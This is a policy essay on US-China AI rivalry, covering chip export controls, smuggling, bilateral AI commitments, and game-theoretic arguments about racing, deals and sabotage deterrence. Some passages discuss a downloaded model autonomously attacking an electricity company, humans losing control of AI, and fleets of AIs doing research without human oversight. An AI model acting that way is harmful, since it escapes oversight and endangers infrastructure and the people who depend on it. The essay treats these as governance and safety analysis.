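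The formula also applies to shortages. If controls leave a country with a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have bought, *k* is 5 even if the price of a chip has not changed. The 25% tariff on licensed H200s matters much less, delaying an ability by about ten weeks at 3-fold progress and five weeks at 10-fold, even if buyers pay the whole tariff.

The calculation assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, estimated in 2024 that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Combined with a *k* of 5, a fourfold disadvantage would lengthen the delay to 2.7 years at 3-fold annual progress, while distillation would shorten it.

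American companies spend far more, so the assumption of equal budgets is false. If their budgets are ten times larger, *k* must also be multiplied by ten, but export controls do not cause that part of the delay.

*k* will also change over time. It falls when Chinese factories make more chips or smugglers bring in more, and it rises when American companies get new chips that China cannot buy. If *k* started at 5 and doubled every year, 3-fold annual progress would cut Chinese costs by a factor of only 1.5 a year. A capability that American developers can barely afford today would then reach China in about four years instead of 18 months.

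Chinese open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about half a year in measured capability. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, that lag roughly corresponds to a total compute disadvantage of only about 3-fold. If it improves 3-fold a year, the disadvantage is less than 2-fold. Chinese developers' actual disadvantage in spending is much larger, so distillation, published methods and good engineering must be offsetting much of it. How much the controls contribute cannot be determined from the lag alone.

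### A fixed ability and a moving frontier

The delay formula applies to an ability of fixed difficulty, such as guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The controls delay when the other country gains that ability, but once it has the ability, further controls do not take it away.

Rivals also care about who has the better model at any given moment. If *k* stays at 5 and budgets are equal, the restricted country has a fifth of the unrestricted country's effective compute however fast algorithms improve, because both benefit from the same progress. How much this gap matters depends on whether the task has a natural limit or requires outdoing an opponent.

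Export controls can fail to prevent proliferation and still preserve an American advantage. Supporters often point to the advantage and critics to the proliferation, and the same figures can support both arguments.

### Whether controls made Chinese developers more efficient

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to find better methods, and V3 offers some direct evidence. To cope with the H800's slow links, DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data between chips and designed the model so that this communication overlapped with calculation. A developer with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this work.

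But this does not show that controls sped up Chinese AI overall. V3's training cost was close to the existing trend, which leaves little unexplained efficiency to credit to the controls. American companies also have strong reasons to save compute. DeepSeek's engineers could have spent the same months making the model better.

If the controls did lead to new methods, publication made them available to everyone. The chip shortage in China would then have lowered costs for developers in third countries too, contrary to the purpose of a nonproliferation policy.

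### Experiments, customers and China's chip supply

Chinese developers have said that limited access to chips holds them back. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of the team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research on its next models. Both had an interest in explaining why they trailed American companies, but they also wanted Washington to drop the controls, so it would be odd for them to exaggerate how well the controls worked.

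Their complaints fit what is known about development costs. Most research compute goes to experiments rather than final training runs, so a country with few chips has to cut experiments long before it becomes unable to train a model.

Efficiency gains also don't close the gap between countries in how many users they can serve or how many AI agents they can run. If two countries adopt a method that doubles the number of agents each chip can run, the one with five times as many chips can still run five times as many agents. Controls may therefore have their most lasting effect on how widely the Chinese economy and army can use AI, and less effect on what the best Chinese model can do.

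In late 2026, though, Beijing was holding back more H200s than Washington was. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports, two anonymous sources told Reuters (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips that have to stay there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

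In principle, 600,000 H200s could do all the arithmetic of V3's final training run in under five hours. But that estimate of 600,000 chips may be too high. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, about six times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest quarter, though Nvidia may have sold many of them earlier or not yet counted them as sales.

Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, even though they need more computing power. Its main alternative is Huawei, which planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, Bloomberg reported in September 2025. Each chip does arithmetic at roughly four-fifths the speed of an H200, so the full year's planned production would provide less computing power than the reported stockpile in Hong Kong. Actual output may have been quite different.

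US rules also limit China's own chip industry. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, need a licence to supply blacklisted Chinese designers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reports that BIS added two designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the blacklist.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restricting chip sales to China gives Huawei a protected market, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)). Both have a commercial interest. China's own import restrictions weaken Huang's argument, because they protect Huawei even when the US permits sales.

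### Users who only need a finished model

Chip controls hardly affect people who download a model. In the UK's tests, each successful takeover of a small company network with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If controls made computing five times as expensive, the cost would rise to about $210, which would not deter a criminal. Most attackers would pay less than that, because they can rent a few chips in a country without restrictions.

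Controls can still delay such attackers indirectly, by delaying the next Chinese model they could download. This works only while the developers who publish their weights need restricted chips and no unrestricted developer publishes an equally good model. The November rule might also add to the supply of open models trained entirely in China. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move their training to China and run the finished models abroad (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

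### Smuggling

SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip, together with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two figures cover different periods, and both are imprecise because smugglers leave few records. But if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, China has obtained more chips through smuggling than it has bought in any single quarter of licensed H200 sales.

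Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, less than 1% of the number that SemiAnalysis' figure implies.

A much larger case may involve Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. As of 1 December 2026, prosecutors had not announced any charges, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). That account relies mostly on press reports citing unnamed officials.

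"Computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, but he insisted that the company had complied with export controls and was improving its safeguards (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Two days earlier, he had already conceded to House members in closed-door questioning that some chips had ended up there. His defence was that Nvidia did not know (Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

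Huang's testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but not how much. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained about intermediaries in third countries and about Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote use was mostly legal until two weeks before the hearing, so it should not count as smuggling, though it weakened the controls in the same way.

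### What controls do to a negotiation

Washington has already bargained with export controls. In September 2025 it extended its trade blacklist to companies that blacklisted firms own. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. The permission to sell H200s also followed a summit with Xi.

The November 2026 rule came out as Trump was preparing for another meeting with Xi, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). The Treasury, which has led trade talks with China, and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). These facts are consistent with both an attempt to gain leverage before the summit and a response to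 pressure from Congress over Megaspeed, and the administration may have had both in mind.

The controls give Washington bargaining power only if China wants what Washington can offer. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s suggests that it puts little value on permission to buy older chips that a later rule could cut off. It might value Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment more, but Washington is least willing to give those up.

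The president would also have to be able to keep such a promise. After Nvidia reinstated Huang in November, lawmakers from both parties called for tighter controls. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the Megaspeed affair "just the tip of the iceberg" (Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026)). Chinese negotiators have good reason to doubt that any relaxation would last, because Washington stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months and tightened the rules on rented chips ten months after relaxing the rules on H200s.

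As AI development becomes more efficient, a US offer to lift chip export controls becomes less valuable to China. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, lifting a control that makes compute five times as expensive would bring China a given ability about eight months sooner. China has little reason to accept permanent limits on its AI in return for an eight-month gain, though it might accept them for the extra computing capacity to serve users.

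The controls may also make a later agreement harder to verify. A treaty that limited training compute would need a count of each country's advanced chips. Nvidia's sales records could provide part of that count for China, although they miss smuggled chips. As China replaces Nvidia's chips with its own, American inspectors would increasingly depend on records that only Chinese companies and officials hold.

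## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans, to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary says the two presidents also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. None of these commitments limits what either country may train, publish or sell, so they do almost nothing to slow the spread of AI capabilities. They could still make the two governments less likely to misread each other in a crisis, a risk that grows as more groups can afford to mount an attack.

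### From Geneva to Beijing

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials held the first talks in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to US technology restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules.

*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia laboratories, calls the results of these early contacts modest (Camp and Bachman, 2025). Camp and Bachman think the most significant advance came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include this affirmation in nearly the same words.

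The Lima statement covers the decision to launch, but not the systems that inform it. It would allow an AI system to produce a missile warning and rank the possible responses for a president who has ten minutes to decide. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, where it promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. China has not accepted that wording. The Lima statement also covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, though Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022.

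Biden left office two months later. In April 2025, Camp and Bachman wrote that the Trump administration had not yet indicated whether it would continue the talks. They suggested putting AI at the top of the agenda for a leaders' summit, which more or less happened in 2026.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) was hopeful, arguing that the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Specialists in DigiChina's Stanford-run forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced channels would achieve. Officials met in Chengdu in July and disagreed about distillation.

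On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system at the talks for AI incidents that threaten national security.

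### The Washington summit of September 2026

On the day of the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi's remarks at the White House suggest that China disagreed. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted them.

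Each government published its own account of the results. Stan quotes the American fact sheet. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI |
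| Next exchange | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Artificial intelligence |

The two accounts differ in little besides the name they use for AI. The Trump administration still uses its new term, for example in *ICYMI* (2026), a White House release about a television interview Trump gave from Shenzhen. China's official English-language reports still used "artificial intelligence" in November.

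Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human, while the White House seems to use it for AI in general. The difference could matter if the two sides ever have to interpret their agreement. Under the researchers' definition, a break-in by one of today's models would not be an "SI incident", so neither side would have to report it. The White House's apparent usage would include such a break-in.

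Neither government has defined what counts as an AI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for the AI channel than the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which some observers have compared it. In that agreement, the two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The United States and China have published no equivalent rule for when officials should use the AI channel.

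Both governments also said they would speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). According to the Chinese statement, they also agreed to sign a memorandum on the subject.

In a speech on 10 November about Washington's aims for the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

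### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they had agreed "minimum guardrails" for AI would be good, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. He described it on CNBC after returning from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

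This pledge is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. A human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. The first half of the pledge applies to any military decision but the second only to major actions, so it is unclear whether an army could let a drone choose a single target by itself. Bessent did not say which actions count as major.

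The Chinese account does not include the pledge. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention armed forces. Beijing may have agreed in private and seen no need to publish the pledge, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a promise. A week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

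It is also unclear whether officials held the AI exchange the two governments had promised for November. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Xinhua's account mentions no separate AI session, no delegates and no agreed document, though it says the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

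Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen stating that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration would not force anyone to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

The next opportunity to clarify any of this is the G20 summit in Miami in December. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expects the two leaders to meet again there.

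### Rules of conduct and lines of communication

Arms control agreements can limit what each party has, as START did. They can also restrict how the parties behave, or just help them communicate. Everything the United States and China have agreed on AI so far restricts behaviour or helps communication, except for the guardrails, which have not been defined.

| Commitment | Type | Can the other side check it? | Effect on the spread of AI |
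|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Rule of conduct | No | None |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, September 2026 | Communication | Yes, by attending | Only if the two sides discuss it |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Communication | Partly: it can test the line, but cannot know what the other leaves out | None directly, but could help after an attack by a third party |
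| Memorandum on military crises, September 2026 | Communication | Partly: a signing would be visible, but only a crisis would show whether anyone answers | None |
| Comparing test methods, which Bessent expects | Communication | Partly: each side sees only what the other shares | Indirect, if test results influence which weights get published |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Undefined | No | Unknown |
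| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026, according to Bessent | Rule of conduct | No | None |

Human control is hard to verify because it depends on software and habits rather than on equipment. Inspectors could count missiles at a base, but the same targeting system can wait for an officer's approval or act without it, and an operator could switch between the two in seconds. Inspectors could learn from logs who approved a strike, but only if an army handed over some of its most secret records and the other side trusted them.

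Even accurate logs would not show how much thought went into an approval. An officer who approves 300 targets in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. Those approvals satisfy the wording of Bessent's pledge, but the officer may be doing little more than confirming the software's suggestions.

The pledges may still have some effect without verification. Neither government wants software to start a war, so each has reason to comply whatever the other does. That incentive is strongest for nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be catastrophic and a few minutes' delay does relatively little harm. It is weaker in air defence or drone warfare, where the side that waits for human approval may lose. As AI gets cheaper and faster, armies will have more to gain from letting weapons act without that approval.

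These rules can still work as AI gets cheaper, whereas a limit on training compute can become obsolete. A promise that a general will approve each major attack means the same thing whether the model used in the attack cost $100 million or $1 million to train. But the promise covers only the US and Chinese armed forces, and cheaper AI increases the number of others who can attack.

### An attacker with a downloaded model

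Suppose a criminal group in a third country wants to damage an American electricity company. It downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese open-weight model that took over a small company network in UK tests, runs it on rented computers, and lets it plan and carry out the attack without supervision.

A criminal group that used its copy of an AI model to cause a power outage, with no Chinese or American officer involved, would not break any US-China commitment. Neither president controls the group or its copy of the model, so the outage would happen even if both armed forces kept every promise about human control. Requiring a person to approve each step would not help much either, because the criminals would approve the steps themselves.

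The attack may look like China's work, which is a danger for both governments. The group could rent servers in Shenzhen, work during Beijing office hours and leave Chinese comments in its code. American investigators would then find a Chinese model, Chinese internet addresses and a victim that a rival state might choose. Moonshot, which developed K3.1 Pro, would have no record of the attack.

An incident channel could help at this point. Washington could send Beijing the server addresses and times of the attack and ask it to preserve the servers' records before the hosting company deleted them. Beijing could shut the servers down, find out who had rented them and report where the operators had connected from. If the trail led to a third country, both governments could ask that country to act.

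A denial by itself would be worth almost nothing, because a guilty government would also deny the attack. Server records are worth more if a guilty government is less likely to supply convincing ones. Suppose investigators see a 50% chance that Beijing ordered the attack. They also guess that an innocent Chinese government would supply convincing records 60% of the time and a guilty one, which would have to forge them, 10% of the time. If the records arrive, the probability that Beijing was responsible falls to

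(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

If Beijing supplies nothing, the probability rises to about 69%. These numbers are illustrative, but a president would probably respond very differently at 14% than at 69%. The channel is therefore much more useful if it carries evidence and both sides have agreed beforehand what evidence to keep and how fast to send it.

The plans made public to date do not go that far. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The channel also has to accept questions from the victim. If each government reported only on its own country's models, the channel would miss the case above, since Beijing would not know that anything had happened until Washington asked.

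A call also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has at times withheld military contact when relations were bad, which is when a disguised attack would be most dangerous.

### What each government wants

Xi has presented China as the side that wants more safety cooperation. Beijing called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

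Xi said at the White House in September, and again in Shenzhen, that AI should stay under human control, according to The Business Times and Xinhua. Remarks to a foreign leader are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately fear, but Xi's have been consistent.

China also has self-interested reasons to call for restraint. American companies lead, so a limit on the most advanced models would constrain the United States more. Chinese commentators, in turn, distrust American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race, after China had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected the United States to tighten its technology controls whatever happened at the talks, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

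The Trump administration wants to stay ahead and to keep its companies free of international rules. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports talking to China but wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. This position allows for a hotline or a pledge about each country's own armed forces, but probably not for an international inspectorate.

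American officials also doubt that China would keep a larger bargain. They accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The distrust extends beyond AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several disputes from around the time of the May visit, including US sanctions on three Chinese firms over satellite imagery that helped Iran strike American forces. Bessent said in his November speech, "Our interests will not always coincide."

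This distrust affects even the incident channel, because a useful warning can reveal what the sender knows. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Telling Beijing which algorithms are affected would help protect Chinese banks and hospitals from criminals who found the same flaws, but would also show Chinese intelligence where to look. Washington has a clear interest in keeping such a discovery secret for as long as it believes nobody else has made it.

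## Whether rivals at parity should race, bargain or deter each other

No agreement between the United States and China so far limits how capable either side's AI may become. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by roughly half a year, and falling development costs help keep that gap small. A small gap makes a binding limit more valuable to both governments, because each has a real chance of losing a race. But it also makes secret cheating more tempting, and falling costs let outsiders join the race whom a bilateral deal does not cover.

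### Why a narrow gap favours a deal

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that DeepSeek's release of R1 is a reason for the United States and China to cooperate, though many in Washington took it as a reason to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may be right to race a rival who has all ten miles to run, but if both start at the same line and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it.

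The argument depends on how much a government dislikes risk. Suppose it values the present balance of power at 50, victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and its utility is the square root of these values. The status quo then has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. Racing with a probability *p* of winning has an expected utility of

*p* × √100 + (1 − *p*) × √0 = 10*p*

The government prefers racing only if *p* exceeds about 71%. At parity, *p* is 50% and racing has a utility of 5, the same as a certain outcome worth 25. Starting a race at parity would therefore be as bad for each government as giving up half of what it has. A government that did not mind risk would race whenever *p* was above 50%.

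A leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse to settle for the status quo, but it might accept better terms. Racing is worth as much to a government as a certain 100*p*², so this leader needs at least 64 points and its rival would take anything above 4. If a deal can divide the full 100 points, the two sides together gain

100 − 100*p*² − 100(1 − *p*)² = 200*p*(1 − *p*)

by not racing. The gain is 50 points at parity, 32 when the leader has an 80% chance and under 10 when it has a 95% chance. In principle there is a deal to be had at any gap, but the two sides have most to gain when they are level. Unequal deals also raise a practical problem. Nobody knows how to divide world power 70 to 30, and the weaker side would fear that the stronger one would later use its advantage to take the rest.

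The chance that a race ends in disaster for everyone strengthens the case for a deal. If racing carries a 15% risk that humans lose control of the AI, and a government considers losing control as bad as defeat, it should race only if its chance of beating its rival is above 83%. If the risk is above about 29%, it should not race even if it is certain to finish first.

### Why a good deal may not hold

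A government that has accepted a deal also has to consider what it could gain by breaking it. Suppose that a country that races secretly while its rival keeps the deal has a 90% chance of winning. At parity, the utilities for one government are then:

| | Rival keeps the deal | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps the deal | 7.1 | 1 |
| Government races | 9 | 5 |

The two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they keep a deal not to race than if they both race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result by treating a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down to make its AI safer falls behind if its rival does not, so both cut safety to the minimum.

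The risk of getting caught can make cheating worse than keeping the deal. Suppose the rival has a probability *d* of noticing the cheating early enough to catch up, which would return both countries to an even race. Cheating then has an expected utility of 5*d* + 9(1 − *d*), which is less than the 7.07 from keeping the deal if *d* is above about 48%. The deal therefore holds in this example if each side thinks the other is at least that likely to catch it in time. Cheaper development lowers *d*, because a country can reach the same capability with a smaller cluster, which is easier to hide.

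*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses these incentives in a fuller model. Two states each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race towards it, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The temptation to win by cutting corners is greatest when the states are level, so near parity a race is the only stable outcome unless they consider losing control very harmful. If they do, each prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If they consider it even more harmful, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

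This contradicts Goldstein and Salib less than it seems to. They compare a deal with a race, whereas Roussel and colleagues ask whether either side would break the deal. Parity makes a deal more valuable but also makes cheating more tempting, so parity helps most if each side can check that the other is complying. Two of the seven people who wrote the Roussel paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but their model does not assume that a pause is stable.

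Some theorists doubt that fear of disaster can restrain anyone. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm from a catastrophe appears equally in every player's payoff, so it cancels out and its size has no effect on the decision to race. The disagreement is over whether a government thinks its own restraint makes disaster less likely. If it expects others to build the same dangerous system anyway, it faces the same risk whether or not it races, and racing affects only its chance of winning. That expectation becomes more realistic as more countries become able to build such a system.

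### Runaway leads and broken treaties

One objection to the footrace analogy is that AI development has no finish line and a larger lead may bring disproportionately larger rewards. In Goldstein and Salib's example, a country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's might gain an extra 5% of world output, while a country whose AI is 10% better might gain an extra 20%. If AI also speeds up AI research, a modest lead could grow by itself, which researchers call a takeoff.

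Some argue that the prospect of an AI takeoff is a reason to race only for a country that is already well ahead. Near parity, the first steps toward takeoff bring the smallest gains, and the rival can match them. This argument holds if the rival can see those steps in time, but it fails if one hidden breakthrough could start the takeoff, because parity would then be the best time to gamble on finding it.

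A more political objection is that China would sign a treaty and violate it. Dodge and Hochberg make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that American law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would let Chinese ones cheat, and they compare this with Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet breaches of nuclear agreements. They also think China wants limits because it is behind and would benefit if everyone slowed down. They think inspections would be nearly useless because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

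In terms of the example above, they believe *d* is close to zero for Chinese cheating and much higher for American cheating. If they are right, Washington should reject any limit on activity that China can hide. The objection is weaker against rules on visible conduct, such as whether companies publish their models' weights.

Dodge and Hochberg instead want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that control of these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, though they disclose that Claude largely wrote that part of the essay. Efficiency gains weaken this policy too, by shortening the delay that chip controls can cause. Denial does more to preserve a relative advantage, which is mainly what Dodge and Hochberg want.

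### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose a way for the two countries to cooperate without giving up AI's benefits. A country that scraps missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but one that stops developing AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. A model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy, so the leading country could remove its rival's disadvantage by sharing its model. However, it could keep its best model secret and share a worse one.

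Their solution is for both governments to set up the world's best AI laboratory, called "OpenSeek". It would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it so that it had the most computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power for running the models, since a country that could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival would gain little from having the same model.

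Each government would then need to know only that no other laboratory was ahead of the joint one, and would not have to monitor every smaller project. Goldstein and Salib think this is feasible because the best systems will probably still need large, conspicuous facilities. Because of the performance effect, cheaper development would help the joint laboratory too, so falling costs would weaken this arrangement less than they would weaken a fixed limit on training compute.

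But the laboratory could make cheating easier. Its scientists would learn the most advanced methods, which either country could then use in a secret national project. Both countries would hold the weights, so spies and thieves could steal them from either one. An equal split of computing power would also require Washington to give up the advantage that its chip controls are meant to protect, so the plan is far from current American policy.

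### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect that no great power would stand by while a rival gained a decisive lead. They propose to turn the threat of sabotage into a stable system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

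The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks has suggested that one clear trigger would be a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without humans. If each side knows that the other can carry out such attacks, neither should rush to build superintelligence, and both have a reason to accept inspections.

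The strategy combines deterrence by sabotage with nonproliferation, including controls on the spread of advanced chips. The two parts deal with different actors. The threat of sabotage can deter a government with billions of dollars' worth of data centres to lose, but not a terrorist group running a downloaded model on rented computers. The United States and China could threaten each other and still share an interest in keeping dangerous models from such groups.

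Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast the proposal with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see it coming and trace it to its source. AI improves gradually, partly out of sight, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the analogy was meant only as an illustration. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation, whereas sabotage aims to stop a project before it succeeds. They add that vague red lines can also deter, since no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

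Cheaper development affects the conditions for this kind of deterrence in different ways.

A state can't threaten a rival's AI project without first detecting it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold uses DeepSeek's R1 to show that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, because better algorithms surprised officials who were watching the hardware. A state could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud service for a military project and attack it.

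A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years if the number needed fell 3-fold each year, and 1,000 if it fell 10-fold. A thousand chips use about 2 megawatts, little enough to be hard to pick out among ordinary industrial sites. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier projects still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily. Their point holds well for a state trying to outdo every rival, but less well for a trigger such as automated AI research, because the difficulty of that ability is fixed and smaller clusters could reach it every year.

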